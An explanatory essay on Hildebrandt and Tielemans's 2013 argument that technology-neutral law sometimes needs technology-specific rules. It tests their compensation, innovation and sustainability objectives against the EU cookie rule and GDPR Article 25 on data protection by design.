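# Hildebrandt and Tielemans on data protection by design and technology-neutral law

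## What technology-neutral law is, and what the 2013 article claims

Technology-neutral law is meant to apply whatever technology people use. Legislators usually try to achieve this by regulating functions or effects without naming devices or techniques. Technology-specific law addresses a particular technology, technique or design. Most lawyers and policymakers who have compared the two prefer the neutral kind and treat the specific kind as a lapse. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, argued that neutral law sometimes depends on specific law, because making rules work the same way across technologies can require writing a rule for one of them.

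Mireille Hildebrandt and Laura Tielemans published the article in 2013 in *Computer Law & Security Review*, volume 29, issue 5, pages 509 to 521. One author's repository page misprints the volume as 19. Hildebrandt is a legal scholar who has held a research professorship in "Interfacing Law and Technology" at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a part-time chair in the computing institute of Radboud University in Nijmegen. Her later books include *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) and a textbook, *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, which grew out of teaching law to computing students.

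Hildebrandt and Tielemans start from what they call a relational view of technology, in which what a technology does depends on how people take it up and on what it makes easy or hard for them. They also hold that technology is in itself neither good nor bad but never neutral, which is almost the same remark the historian Melvin Kranzberg made in the 1980s. By this they deny that adopting a technology can leave everything else as it was. This sense of "neutral" is easy to confuse with the sense in which a law is neutral between technologies because it treats them alike.

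An example (not theirs) shows how the denial could lead to their thesis. Suppose a law forbids anyone to open another person's correspondence. A paper letter travels in a sealed envelope, while an unencrypted email is readable at each server that handles it. The rule applies equally to both, but the letter writer has far more secrecy than the email writer. To give them equal protection, the legislature would have to add a provision about email.

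Like Hildebrandt and Tielemans, Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, finds it hard to maintain that artefacts are value-neutral, since they come with functions and people judge the goals those functions serve. But Leenes, following the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, holds that regulation is justified by harm, which people often cause without machines, and never by the mere presence of technology. This is compatible with the 2013 thesis, which calls for technology-specific law when the substance of human rights is threatened, not just because a technology is new.

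### One rule, drafted twice

The clearest pair of examples is two versions of the US Pen Register Act, which Paul Ohm (2010) compared in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*. The Act governs devices that record whom someone contacts without recording what is said. The older version covered a device that identifies the "numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted on the telephone line" to which it is attached. In 2001 Congress replaced this with "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The new wording does not depend on a telephone line, so it covers the address line of an email and will cover whatever replaces email, provided that messages still have to be addressed.

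Few statutes are entirely technology-neutral or entirely technology-specific. The US law against computer hacking looks specific because it defines a computer by listing types (electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical). But Ohm points out that Congress meant the list to cover every possibility, and a federal appeals court has read it to include every mobile phone and iPod. Courts can also extend a law that names one technology to cover others. Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, cites the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which binds any "video tape service provider" but includes "similar audio visual material" in its definition of that term. In 2012 a district court relied on that phrase to apply the Act to online video, reasoning that Congress cared about the content and not how it was delivered.

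Birnhack connects this to an old distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example was a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers a car but may or may not cover an electric wheelchair. Technology-specific law is like a rule, because people know in advance what it covers, but it misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. Technology-neutral law is like a standard. Judges and regulators work out much of its content afterwards, case by case, so choosing neutrality moves some power from the legislature to the courts.

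Technology-neutral law also gives companies less certainty about how to comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares a duty to install a named component with a duty to reach a stated level of performance. Any company can follow the first, but companies, especially small ones, have to guess which technology would satisfy the second. Some regulators therefore add a little specific guidance to the neutral rule by giving examples of technologies that qualify.

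### How the principle entered EU law

Technology neutrality took hold in EU law through telecommunications. Directive 2002/21/EC, the framework for electronic communications networks and services, required member states to ensure that their regulators took "the utmost account" of the desirability of making regulation technologically neutral. According to a recital, this meant that regulation should neither impose a particular type of technology nor discriminate in favour of one. Neutrality was not absolute, because the same recital allowed proportionate steps to promote certain services, such as digital television.

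The reasons for technology neutrality were economic. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) interpret the ban on imposing a technology as the fundamental rule, meant to let the market decide which technologies succeed. Regulation may influence that outcome but must not settle it in advance. They add that nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral without analysing its economic effects. On this reading, a statute's wording proves little, because a text that mentions no technology may still heavily favour one if only one kind of network can comply at reasonable cost.

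Data protection law adopted a similar principle for a different reason. A recital of the 1995 Data Protection Directive stated that the scope of protection must not depend on the techniques used, since this would create a serious risk of circumvention. The concern was that an organisation could escape its duties by changing its filing method. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which belonged to the same legislative package as the telecommunications framework, also aimed to protect users equally regardless of the technologies used. The European Commission's January 2012 proposal for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combined the two approaches in a recital stating that protection should be "technologically neutral" and giving the same reason as the 1995 Directive, the risk of circumvention.

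The term "technology-neutral" thus served both to keep the state from favoring particular technologies and to keep companies from evading the law. These aims can conflict. A regulator who closes a loophole with a rule about one tracking technique advances the second aim but may undermine the first.

### The law as it stood in 2013

When the article came out, the 1995 Directive was still the general data protection law. It defined personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it called the data subject. A customer number counted if someone could trace it to a customer. Most duties fell on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needed a legal ground for the processing and a specified purpose, had to keep the data accurate and secure, and had to let data subjects see what it held about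 them. None of these duties referred to a particular technology, and "processing" meant more or less any operation on data, from collection to destruction.

The ePrivacy Directive added rules for electronic communications. From 2002, one of them required anyone who stored or read information on a user's device to inform the user and offer a chance to refuse. Amendments in 2009 replaced the right to refuse with a consent requirement, and the amended provision is the cookie rule. Both instruments were directives, so each member state wrote its own national version. The GDPR was to be a regulation, directly applicable in all of what were then 27 member states. It was still under negotiation in 2013, was adopted by the EU in 2016, and has applied since May 2018.

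Both the 1995 Directive and the GDPR have been described as technology neutral. Stanford CIS (2012), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that proponents of the Directive had praised it as technology neutral and thought this would help it last. Kamara (2017), in *Co-regulation in EU personal data protection*, calls the GDPR "a technology-neutral law" and adds that it endorses certification and technical standards. When a statute stays general, someone still has to specify what a compliant system looks like.

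### The debate the article joined

Scholars had been questioning the principle for some years by 2013. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated it as a policy one-liner and found that it had several meanings. It could mean equal treatment of online and offline conduct, no discrimination between technologies with the same effects, or laws that leave room for later inventions. After examining electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications, and the misuse of devices in cybercrime and copy protection, Koops judged the third meaning the most useful for legislators, but treated it as a matter of degree. On this view, a statute should be abstract enough to be sustainable, but no more abstract than legal certainty allows. The right balance depends, among other things, on how turbulent the technology is and how urgently people need legal certainty. Koops's remedies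 combine abstract and concrete rules, for example by placing them side by side and evaluating them periodically.

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, likewise found that people who invoked neutrality meant different things by it, and doubted whether it achieved what legislators wanted. Reed listed futureproofing and encouraging people to develop and adopt the regulated technology among its aims. These aims may conflict, because a duty vague enough to outlast several generations of products may leave the maker of the first one unsure what it is lawful to build, and investors dislike that uncertainty.

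Ohm attacked technology neutrality directly, arguing that legislators should stop treating it as a principle at all. The main example is a 1994 statute that requires telecommunications carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Congress held its hearings almost entirely about digital telephone switches but wrote the statute in technology-neutral terms. In 2005 the communications regulator extended it to broadband internet and internet telephony, over the objections of universities and libraries, and a federal court upheld the extension. The statute had kept up with technology, as neutral statutes are supposed to, but it now applied to services that the evidence before Congress had barely covered.

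Ohm's alternative is the technology sunset. A surveillance law about telephones does not cover the internet, so when people move to the internet, the executive has to return to the legislature and argue publicly for new powers. Ohm also thinks a law can be too specific. Congress once required reports on an FBI internet monitoring tool and identified it by its product name, DCS-1000, which Ohm calls a mistake. An earlier provision aimed at the same tool referred to devices on a "packet-switched data network", which Ohm thinks is about right.

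Ohm's argument rests on distrust of an executive that gathers information in secret, whereas European data protection law deals largely with companies and ordinary public bodies. A law that lapses whenever companies change their technique gives them a reason to change it, which is the circumvention the 1995 drafters feared. Ohm also concedes that specific statutes are only safe to enact because neutral background rules, chiefly the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, cover whatever the statutes miss. Hildebrandt and Tielemans argue that neutral law in turn needs specific law to protect what it does not.

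Birnhack suggested that supposedly neutral law may already be technology-specific without its drafters having noticed. The method, called reverse engineering, is to identify a statute's unstated assumptions about technology, and Birnhack found two in the 1995 Directive. The first is that data sit in a database, a large structured store. The second is that data move in a straight line: a controller collects, stores and uses them, and perhaps passes them to another controller, with a responsible party at each stage and only a few points where the data subject can step in. Social networks fit this second assumption poorly because their users constantly supply data about one another. Birnhack grants that the Directive was more neutral than one might expect of a text from the early 1990s built on laws of the 1970s, but still concludes that purely neutral legislation is largely "a myth".

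I expect defenders of neutrality to find this objection the hardest to answer, because better drafting does not remove it. People tend to notice the picture only when a new technology doesn't match it.

All four had also listed reasons that people give for neutrality, whether or not they accepted them:

| Author | Reasons listed for technology-neutral law |
|---|---|
| Koops | achieving specific results; functional equivalence between modes of activity; non-discrimination between technologies with the same effects; room for future developments |
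| Reed | futureproofing; equivalence of online and offline; encouraging development and uptake of the technology |
| Ohm | consistency; keeping up with technological change; the limited competence of legislatures |
| Birnhack | flexibility; innovation; harmonisation |

Hildebrandt and Tielemans also list three objectives. The innovation and sustainability objectives have clear forerunners in the table, but the compensation objective does not. It calls for technology-specific law where a particular design threatens the substance of human rights. Their thesis depends on this objective, the only one of the three that requires a legislature to name a technology. They illustrate all three with the cookie rule, then use them to test the duty of data protection by design, which in 2013 existed at EU level only as an article in the Commission's draft.

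## The three aims of neutrality, tested on the cookie rule

Hildebrandt and Tielemans describe the compensation objective as the need for technology-specific law whenever a particular design threatens the substance of human rights. The innovation objective is the need to keep legal rules from privileging or discriminating against particular designs in ways that would stifle innovation. The sustainability objective, which does not concern the environment, is the need to legislate at the right level of abstraction so that the law does not go out of date too soon.

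A legislator has to do something different for each objective. For compensation, the legislator checks whether a design weakens an existing right and, if it does, adds a rule. For innovation, the legislator checks which companies would struggle to comply, however neutral the wording. Sustainability depends mostly on wording, because the drafter has to find terms that will still cover the right conduct when products have changed.

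Hildebrandt restated the objectives in her 2015 book, in passages that she reproduces in *Legal Protection by Design*. There the compensation objective covers erosion that occurs "as a side-effect of a new technology", so it applies even if nobody intended the harm. The book also defines neutrality to mean that the mere emergence of a new information and communication infrastructure should not diminish the substance and effectiveness of legal protection. On this definition, a law is neutral if people keep their protection when the technology changes, and its wording matters only as a means to that.

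### Why technology is never neutral

The slogan comes from the first of six "laws" that Kranzberg published in 1986. He meant that technologies have consequences well beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different places. One of his examples was the pesticide DDT, which Western countries restricted because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it against malaria.

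Hildebrandt (2008), in *Legal and Technological Normativity*, had already given lawyers a more precise version. She defined the normativity of a technology as the way it invites, enforces, inhibits or rules out types of behaviour, whatever its designer intended. Her example, borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is the Berlin key, which a resident has to push through the keyhole to the far side of the door. Once inside, the resident can close the door only by turning the key, which locks it. The key's designer wanted that result, but Hildebrandt stresses that many such effects are unplanned. She also separates normativity from morality, because describing how a device channels behaviour does not settle whether the result is good.

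Some designs leave people a choice, while others remove it. Hildebrandt imagines a house that displays how much energy its occupants are using, which may lead them to change their habits. A house that blocks the washing machine once they pass a threshold doesn't leave that decision to them. Written law can rarely prevent an action in this way. A tired driver can lose their licence under a statute, but the car will still start, whereas a car that detects fatigue could prevent them from driving on. A design can therefore defeat a legal norm even if the norm's wording stays the same.

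Hildebrandt follows the philosopher Don Ihde in holding that a technology can always fit into a society in more than one way. The view is therefore relational and does not treat technology as an independent force, which leaves legislators something to decide.

### From "never neutral" to specific law

One can reconstruct the argument for the 2013 thesis in four steps:

1. Designs change what people can easily do, including what they can do to each other.
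2. A legal right often relies on things that older designs made difficult, so the same words may protect it less well in a new technical setting.
3. The law is neutral only if protection survives the change of setting.
4. Where general wording cannot restore the protection, the legislature has to write a rule aimed at the design.

The cookie fits these steps, as do the sealed letter and the unencrypted email. A browser that accepts cookies by default lets a distant company store data on a stranger's computer and read it back. A law against trespass bars the company from entering the stranger's house, but not from accessing the computer this way.

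The first two steps are plausible factual claims. The third is a definition, and the argument seems paradoxical only because of it. Someone who thinks neutral law means the same rules for every technology could accept all the facts and call the new rule a justified exception. That person and Hildebrandt might support the same statute, but they would judge inaction differently. On Hildebrandt's view, a legislature that leaves the old text alone while protection weakens has not been neutral.

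EU legislators had reasoned similarly eleven years before the article. In a recital to the 2002 ePrivacy Directive (*Directive 2002/58/EC*), they worried that special rules for communications services, alongside general rules for other components, might not protect privacy "in a technologically neutral way". To make protection neutral, they suggested placing a specific duty on manufacturers of certain types of equipment to build in safeguards.

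One weakness in the argument is that someone has to decide when a design threatens the substance of a right, and nobody can measure substance. Hildebrandt answers on democratic grounds that legislators enact or condone legal norms, so nobody should change the scope of those norms without involving the people concerned. In her textbook, *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, she also expects courts to step in. She takes her method from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who asks whether a new practice infringes values that people already hold. This makes existing protection the baseline, even though some of it was accidental. No legislature decided, for example, that shopkeepers should forget which shelves a customer had looked at. Hildebrandt accepts that a new infrastructure may rearrange our norms to some extent, but objects when it erases the substance of a value merely to suit a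 business model or more efficient administration. Legislators could easily disagree about which of these is happening.

In *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, Almada (2024) treats technology-neutral regulation as nothing more than the delegation of power to determine what the law requires. Almada wants scholars to study who holds that power instead of whether a legal text mentions technology.

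A more serious objection is that a rule describing a function might work just as well as one naming a technology. A legislature worried about hidden identifiers can regulate the act of writing to another person's device without naming any particular identifier. Such a rule has neutral wording and a specific target. If it counts as technology-specific, the 2013 thesis becomes easier to defend but less surprising, since few supporters of neutrality would object. A rule that names a technique is strictly necessary only where any description of its function that covers the harmful design would also cover many harmless ones.

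Specific rules also become outdated, and they invite the circumvention that the drafters of the 1995 directive feared. The compensation objective is in tension with sustainability, because fitting a rule more closely to a current threat makes it less likely to fit future ones.

### A rival division

Winston Maxwell, a lawyer, and Marc Bourreau, an economist, divided the subject differently in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, identifying three meanings of neutrality. The first is that standards against harms such as radio interference should state a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. The second is that the same regulatory principles apply to every technology. The third is that regulators should not push the market toward a structure they prefer.

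Leaving companies to choose the means and refusing to pick winners both serve the innovation objective. Uniform principles serve sustainability, because a regulator can take on a new technology without first asking whether the technology falls within its jurisdiction. Maxwell and Bourreau cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which can apply its ban on unfair and deceptive practices to any business model. But they warn that the same freedom may tempt regulators to intervene in new markets too early, and that companies unsure of the rules may delay investment.

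Nothing in their list matches the compensation objective. The closest case is nuclear safety, where they accept that standards based on results may be unsuitable because the risk is high and compliance is hard to verify. Online tracking is far less dangerous, but compliance is also hard to verify once the data have gone to a company's server. Their reasoning therefore offers some economic support for specific rules about tracking.

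The two approaches differ most on timing. Maxwell and Bourreau think neutrality matters more when a technology's future is less certain. They hold that mistaken intervention in new internet business models does more harm than mistaken inaction. The compensation objective is a reason to act earlier, because an industry that has grown up around a design will fight to keep it. The innovation and compensation objectives can therefore support opposite decisions about the same new product, and Hildebrandt and Tielemans do not rank them in their definitions.

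### What the cookie rule requires

A cookie is a short string of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Engineers designed it so that a server could keep track of a visitor between page views. Only the domain that set a cookie can read it, but a modern web page loads pieces from many domains, and each can set its own. Tomíšek explains in *Cookies and EU Law* (2023) how advertising companies use these third-party cookies. They redirect a browser's request for an image or script through each other's domains, passing identifiers along, until they can match their identifiers for the same user and share what each has recorded. Cookies thus became the basis of an advertising system, which is the kind of side effect Hildebrandt has in mind.

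In 2002 the European Union declared a user's device, and any information stored on it, part of the private sphere that human rights law protects. It also called cookies potentially "a legitimate and useful tool". Article 5(3) tried to respect both points, and the European Union's *Directive 2009/136/EC* (2009) then rewrote it:

| | 2002 text | 2009 text |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Using an electronic communications network to store information on a user's device or read information stored there | Storing information on the device or reading information stored there, by any route |
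| Condition | Clear information, and a right to refuse | Consent, after clear information |
| Exception for transmission | Storage or access for the sole purpose of carrying out or facilitating a transmission | Storage or access for the sole purpose of carrying out a transmission |
| Exception for services | Whatever is strictly necessary for an online service the user explicitly requested | The same |

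The exception for services covers a cookie that records the contents of a shopping basket but not one that tracks the user for an advertiser.

Tomíšek traces the 2009 consent requirement to the European Parliament, which had proposed "prior, explicit consent" during the negotiations over the original directive. Advertisers and other businesses objected, and the Council, which represents national governments, substituted the right to refuse. In 2008 the Parliament proposed consent again, with a clause under which browser settings would count as prior consent. The Commission rejected this. The Parliament then proposed consent without the clause, and the Commission and the Council accepted.

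The amendment left some confusion. Its drafters wrote "prior consent" into the neighbouring provisions on traffic data and marketing calls, but in Article 5(3) only that the user "has given" consent. Their recital still referred to a right to refuse, and allowed users to express consent through browser settings where this was technically possible and effective. Thirteen member states relied on that recital to argue that nothing had really changed. The GDPR later settled most of this. The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, and since 2018 that definition has required a clear affirmative act. According to Tomíšek, default browser settings and simply continuing to browse no longer suffice.

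### The rule judged by each aim

Hildebrandt and Tielemans used the 2009 amendment to illustrate why their objectives matter. This section applies those objectives to how the rule has worked since then. The conclusions are not theirs and rely on evidence they could not have had.

The rule's scope serves the aim of compensation well. The rule covers "information", whether or not it is personal data, so a company cannot escape by arguing that a random string identifies nobody. It thereby protects the device itself, which the general law did not. But the remedy is weak because consent leaves each user to police an industry one website at a time. Tomíšek cites a 2020 study of the five leading consent tools on the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. The median consent dialogue listed 315 third parties, and the text describing them averaged 7,985 words, which takes more than half an hour to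 read.

People evidently don't read cookie banners. Soheil Human, a researcher at the Austrian university IT:U, has asked hundreds of people at public talks whether they remember what they agreed to in yesterday's banners, and reports that nobody does. Audiences at talks are not a proper sample, but the answer will surprise few web users. It is also hard to establish whether a banner is lawful. In *Are cookie banners indeed compliant with the law?*, Santos, Bielova and Matte (2019) defined 22 legal requirements for a banner, drawing some from legal sources and others from the expertise of computer scientists. They then had to ask which requirements software could check and which needed a human.

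The rule also regulates the wrong step. Most of the threat comes from companies pooling data across websites, but the rule applies when data is stored on the device. A site that counts its own visitors with a first-party cookie therefore needs consent, just as an advertising exchange does. A rule on pooling would have been more technology-specific and would probably have served the aim of compensation better.

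The cookie rule has a mixed record on the innovation objective. It also covers web storage, a browser feature with much more room than a cookie, and ETags, which exploit the browser's cache, so in that sense it favours no design. But Google developed two systems meant to target advertisements with less intrusion, and Tomíšek concludes that both needed the same consent under Article 5(3) as third-party cookies. One of them, Topics, had the browser itself work out a user's interests and share them with websites in a limited way. A law that treats intrusive and less intrusive designs alike does little to encourage less intrusive ones. Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire both systems, though its reasons went well beyond this rule.

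The two versions of the cookie rule show how drafting affects sustainability. The 2002 text applied only when someone used a communications network. The record company Sony BMG then sold music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers and made them easier to attack. The rule did not apply because the software had not arrived over a network. In 2009 legislators removed the reference to networks and mentioned CDs and USB keys in a recital. The rule failed because its drafters had tied it to one way of reaching the computer, while the part they wrote by function has lasted much better. This supports the objection that functional drafting can often achieve what technology-specific law is meant to achieve.

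### Fingerprinting and the attempts at reform

Functional drafting also has limits, as fingerprinting has shown. A website can often recognise a browser from its combination of version, operating system, screen resolution and similar details, without storing anything. In 2014 the EU's national data protection authorities jointly took the view that Article 5(3) applies if making the fingerprint involves storing or accessing information on the device. Tomíšek reads this as covering active fingerprinting, where a script queries the device, but not passive fingerprinting, which uses only what the browser sends with every request. If so, the rule favours the technique that users are least able to notice or block.

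The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the authorities' earlier joint body, interpreted the rule broadly in its Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024. It considers that a company gains access to information when it gets a device to send that information back, so the rule can cover tracking pixels, tracking links and some uses of IP addresses. Courts may still disagree with this interpretation. The 2009 wording has survived, but regulators now determine much of what it means, as one would expect from Almada's account of delegation.

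Legislators have found it harder to replace the rule. In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation that would have covered fingerprinting expressly. The Parliament wanted browsers to block tracking by default and to send websites binding signals of the user's choice. The Council took four years and at least twelve drafts to reach a position, and then dropped the obligations on browsers. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal. A specific rule can therefore outlast its usefulness because legislators cannot agree on a replacement, and a legislature that relies on specific law for compensation has to expect this.

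In November 2025 the Commission proposed a different approach in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that needed the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The GDPR would govern storage or access involving an individual's personal data, and Article 5(3) would still cover the rest. Websites could measure their own audiences without consent. Users could refuse consent with a single click, and a site would then have to wait six months before asking again. Once technical standards existed, most websites would also have to follow the choices users set in their browsers.

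The exemption for audience measurement would help innovation by easing the burden on a largely harmless use. The browser signal is the more promising part for compensation, because a user could decide once and software would send the decision to every site. It also revives the Parliament's 2008 idea, but browser settings could now convey a refusal. The division between two laws looks like a step backwards for sustainability, because companies would again have a reason to argue about whether an identifier is personal data, which Article 5(3) had made unnecessary.

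## The duty to build data protection into systems, from the 2012 draft to Article 25

Data protection by design, the other provision that Hildebrandt and Tielemans examined, obliges the controller to use technical and organisational measures to build data protection principles into any system that processes personal data. It singles out no device, whereas the cookie rule regulates one act on one kind of equipment.

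Hildebrandt's textbook describes the duty to build data protection into systems as a new obligation that the 1995 Directive did not contain. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, finds partial forerunners, mostly about security. German law had gone furthest, requiring information systems to process as little personal data as possible.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar position in 2008, in *I v Finland*. A woman with HIV suspected that people without authorisation had read her hospital records, but she had no proof because the hospital's system did not log who opened them. Finnish law entitled her to compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the Court held that this was not enough and that Finland owed her "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place. The design of the records system had made her legal right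 nearly useless, and the compensation objective concerns this kind of erosion.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

Hildebrandt and Tielemans worked from Article 23 of the Commission's 2012 proposal. It became Article 25 of the GDPR with several changes:

| | Draft Article 23 (2012) | Article 25 (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| What the controller weighs | State of the art and cost | Also the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people's rights and freedoms |
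| Examples given | None | Pseudonymisation as a measure, data minimisation as a principle |
| Default settings | Only necessary data, kept no longer than necessary and not open to an indefinite number of people | Much the same, but individuals may choose to open their data to others |
| Who can add detail | The Commission, through delegated acts and technical standards | No equivalent power; certification can help to show compliance |
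| Maximum fine | €1 million, or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher |

Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately.

The most important change for the 2013 thesis is that the Commission lost its proposed power to add detail. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission makes to supplement a statute, without a full legislative procedure. Under the draft, the Commission could have used such acts to set design requirements "applicable across sectors, products and services", and could also have laid down technical standards. The statute would have stayed neutral while the Commission wrote technology-specific rules under it and revised them as products changed. But by March 2012 almost every national delegation in the Council of the European Union thought the proposal as a whole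 contained too many delegated acts, and the final text left this power out.

Bygrave notes that the three institutions' versions were otherwise more alike than different. The Parliament wanted to extend the duty to processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, and to stop controllers from taking cost into account. It also wanted to make data protection by design a condition of public tenders. Article 25 includes none of these proposals, and a recital says only that public tenders should take the principles "into consideration".

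### How Article 25 works

Article 25 binds only controllers directly. They may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, which passes some of the duty on by contract. Under Recital 78, producers of products and services "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. A hospital that buys software for patient records is therefore responsible for a design it did not make, while the software company has no duty under Article 25 unless it also handles the data.

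The duty begins when the controller decides how to process the data and continues until the processing ends. It applies even when the risk isn't high, unlike the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of how the processing could affect people.

The first paragraph of Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures, and the controller works out what is appropriate from the factors in the table. *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* interprets this to mean that measures must be feasible, including in light of the business model. However, a company cannot justify a disproportionate risk by arguing that its business would fail without it. Hildebrandt also points out that the relevant risks are those to "natural persons", a wider group than the people whose data the company holds. For example, a lender's profile of one neighbourhood can harm a resident who has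 never dealt with the lender.

Under the second paragraph, unless the individual intervenes, the system may by default process only the data necessary for each specific purpose and may not expose them to an indefinite number of people. The list of factors, including cost, appears only in the first paragraph, and Bygrave concludes that the default duty applies "apparently without qualification". However, the controller chooses the purpose and can weaken the duty by defining that purpose broadly, which makes more data necessary.

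Certification under the third paragraph of Article 25 can help show compliance but is not enough by itself. Article 83 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) places breaches of Article 25 in the lower of two tiers of fines. The maximum fine for breaching the data protection principles themselves is twice as high, at €20 million or 4% of turnover. The regulation also gives companies smaller incentives to build in data protection. Regulators must consider a company's design measures when they set a fine for any breach of the regulation, and a company that had made stolen data unreadable may not have to notify the people concerned.

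The measures that Article 25 requires can change while its wording stays the same. Suppose that in 2018 a company launches a fitness app that turns heart-rate recordings into training advice. The model is too large to run on a phone, so the company has to upload the recordings. Appropriate measures might be to encrypt them, store them under a code and delete them once the server has produced the advice. Some years later, ordinary phones can run the model. If the company can now give the same advice at reasonable cost without collecting the recordings, it will struggle to justify the upload and will have to consider a redesign.

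The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 4/2019, finalised in October 2020, treat "state of the art" as something a controller has to keep reassessing. They tie the term to technology available on the market, so a controller would not have to act on a laboratory prototype.

Knowledge of risks also changes. In January 2018, people noticed that a worldwide map of exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of military bases. After that, a designer could hardly assume that pooling many users' routes made them harmless. The default duty, by contrast, would have required the same thing before and after the discovery, namely that a runner's routes stay private until the runner decides to share them.

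### The duty judged by each aim

Hildebrandt and Tielemans tested the draft duty against their three objectives. Hildebrandt later viewed Article 25 favourably on the compensation objective, describing it as a duty to build in protection that technical systems would otherwise make illusory. The following assessment of the final text is not theirs.

Article 25 serves the compensation objective indirectly, because it names no technology except pseudonymisation, which it gives as an example. Each controller has to supply the specifics by asking what its own design does to people and then changing it. This covers designs no legislator has heard of, but it leaves the first decision with the company that profits from the design. The draft would have let the Commission overrule a whole industry's decisions with a binding rule, whereas a regulator now usually has to investigate one company at a time,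 often after the harm is done. The draft therefore fitted the 2013 thesis better than the final text does.

The duty leaves room for innovation because it favours no design and lets companies choose the means. The "state of the art" criterion could even reward invention, since a cheap new safeguard raises what regulators may expect from everyone. But that depends on a market for safeguards, and Bygrave doubts that there is much of one. Many controllers are too small to influence what suppliers build, and powerful businesses and governments depend on methods that strong privacy design would obstruct. The Commission's detailed rules would have made it clearer to small companies how much they had to do, at the risk of locking in the solutions that officials preferred.

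The duty does best on sustainability, because its reference to the state of the art stays current as technology changes. But its neutral wording assumes, without saying so, that whoever uses a system also shapes it, and that assumption may become outdated. Bygrave observes that the design stage in Article 25 is the moment when a company becomes a controller, which may come long after someone else designed and manufactured the device. The Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium write standards that affect the processing of huge amounts of personal data, but neither is plausibly a controller. Birnhack found a similar hidden assumption in the 1995 Directive.

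### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt regards Article 25 as one instance of the broader idea of legal protection by design, a term she coined for building the protection of fundamental rights and the rule of law into information and communication infrastructure. Law has long relied on written text, which people can read, interpret and dispute. She argues that as software takes over more decisions, the protection this offers will fade unless someone rebuilds it in the software.

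Hildebrandt calls the steering of behaviour by technology, as with the Berlin key, "techno-regulation". Legal protection by design must meet two further conditions. Its scope must come from democratic participation, including that of the legislature, and the people subject to it must be able to contest it in court.

She also rejects "legal by design", the attempt to write legal rules into self-enforcing code. One of her examples is a contract that requires an employee to drive a truck from one place to another within a reasonable time. A programmer has to decide in advance which inputs count as reasonable, while a court can consider afterwards what happened, such as a road closure. Hildebrandt regards a "law" that nobody can disobey as discipline or administration rather than law.

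She objects to voluntary privacy by design on more commercial grounds. A company that protects its users out of conscience may lose out to competitors that don't, whereas a legal duty binds them all.

Article 25 only partly meets Hildebrandt's two conditions. The Parliament and the Council enacted it, but the controller's employees and suppliers decide most of what it means in a given product. An impact assessment could give the people affected a say in that decision, but the controller has to seek their views only "where appropriate". Hildebrandt notes that earlier versions of the GDPR worded this requirement more strongly. The law provides better for contestability, since individuals can complain to a regulator or go directly to court. However, they first have to find out how the system works, and the GDPR does not oblige controllers to publish their impact assessments.

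### Can anyone comply with it, or enforce it?

When the GDPR was still a draft, Koops and Leenes argued that privacy rules cannot be hardcoded. Someone has to apply terms such as "necessary" and "legitimate interests" to the facts. Software can delete a record after thirty days, but it can't determine whether thirty days is the right period. They preferred to read the duty as a way to get the people who run systems to think about privacy. Bygrave quotes their view with approval and calls Article 25 a "conversation-starter" between regulators and engineers.

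Hildebrandt agrees that legal norms need interpretation. The objection therefore counts against "legal by design" and much less against Article 25, which also accepts organisational measures, such as rules about which staff may open a file. It is weakest against the default duty, because making a profile private from the start takes one line of code, and a regulator can check it by opening a new account. The mindset reading is hard to enforce, since a regulator can hardly fine a company for failing to think about privacy, so if the duty is to have any force it must concern what companies build.

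Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann (2021), in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, propose a middle course, which is to keep the parameters of a decision separate from the program code so that users can inspect and change them. In the fitness app, the retention period would then be a visible setting. This helps with rules that have such a parameter, but does little for a judgement such as whether the company should collect heart rates at all.

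Bygrave argues that Article 25 is vague, that the incentives to obey it are weak, and that its legal language is like encrypted text to the engineers who are meant to follow it. Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, think Article 25 could lead either to "business as usual", with companies adding procedures, or to a burst of new system architectures. In a summary of the paper, Rubinstein calls Article 25 misaligned with privacy engineering methods.

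Guidance has resolved part of this. The Norwegian regulator worked with software developers and security experts to write a guide that engineers can follow. According to Lexgo's *Data protection by design by default*, it covers seven activities: training, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines give design examples for each data protection principle, but the Board insists that Article 25 prescribes no particular measure and that what matters is whether the chosen measures work. A regulator can therefore find a company's measures ineffective even if the company followed all the guidance.

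The enforcement record suggests that Article 25 adds something to the other rules, even though a badly designed system will usually break one of those rules too, and regulators often cite Article 25 alongside another rule.

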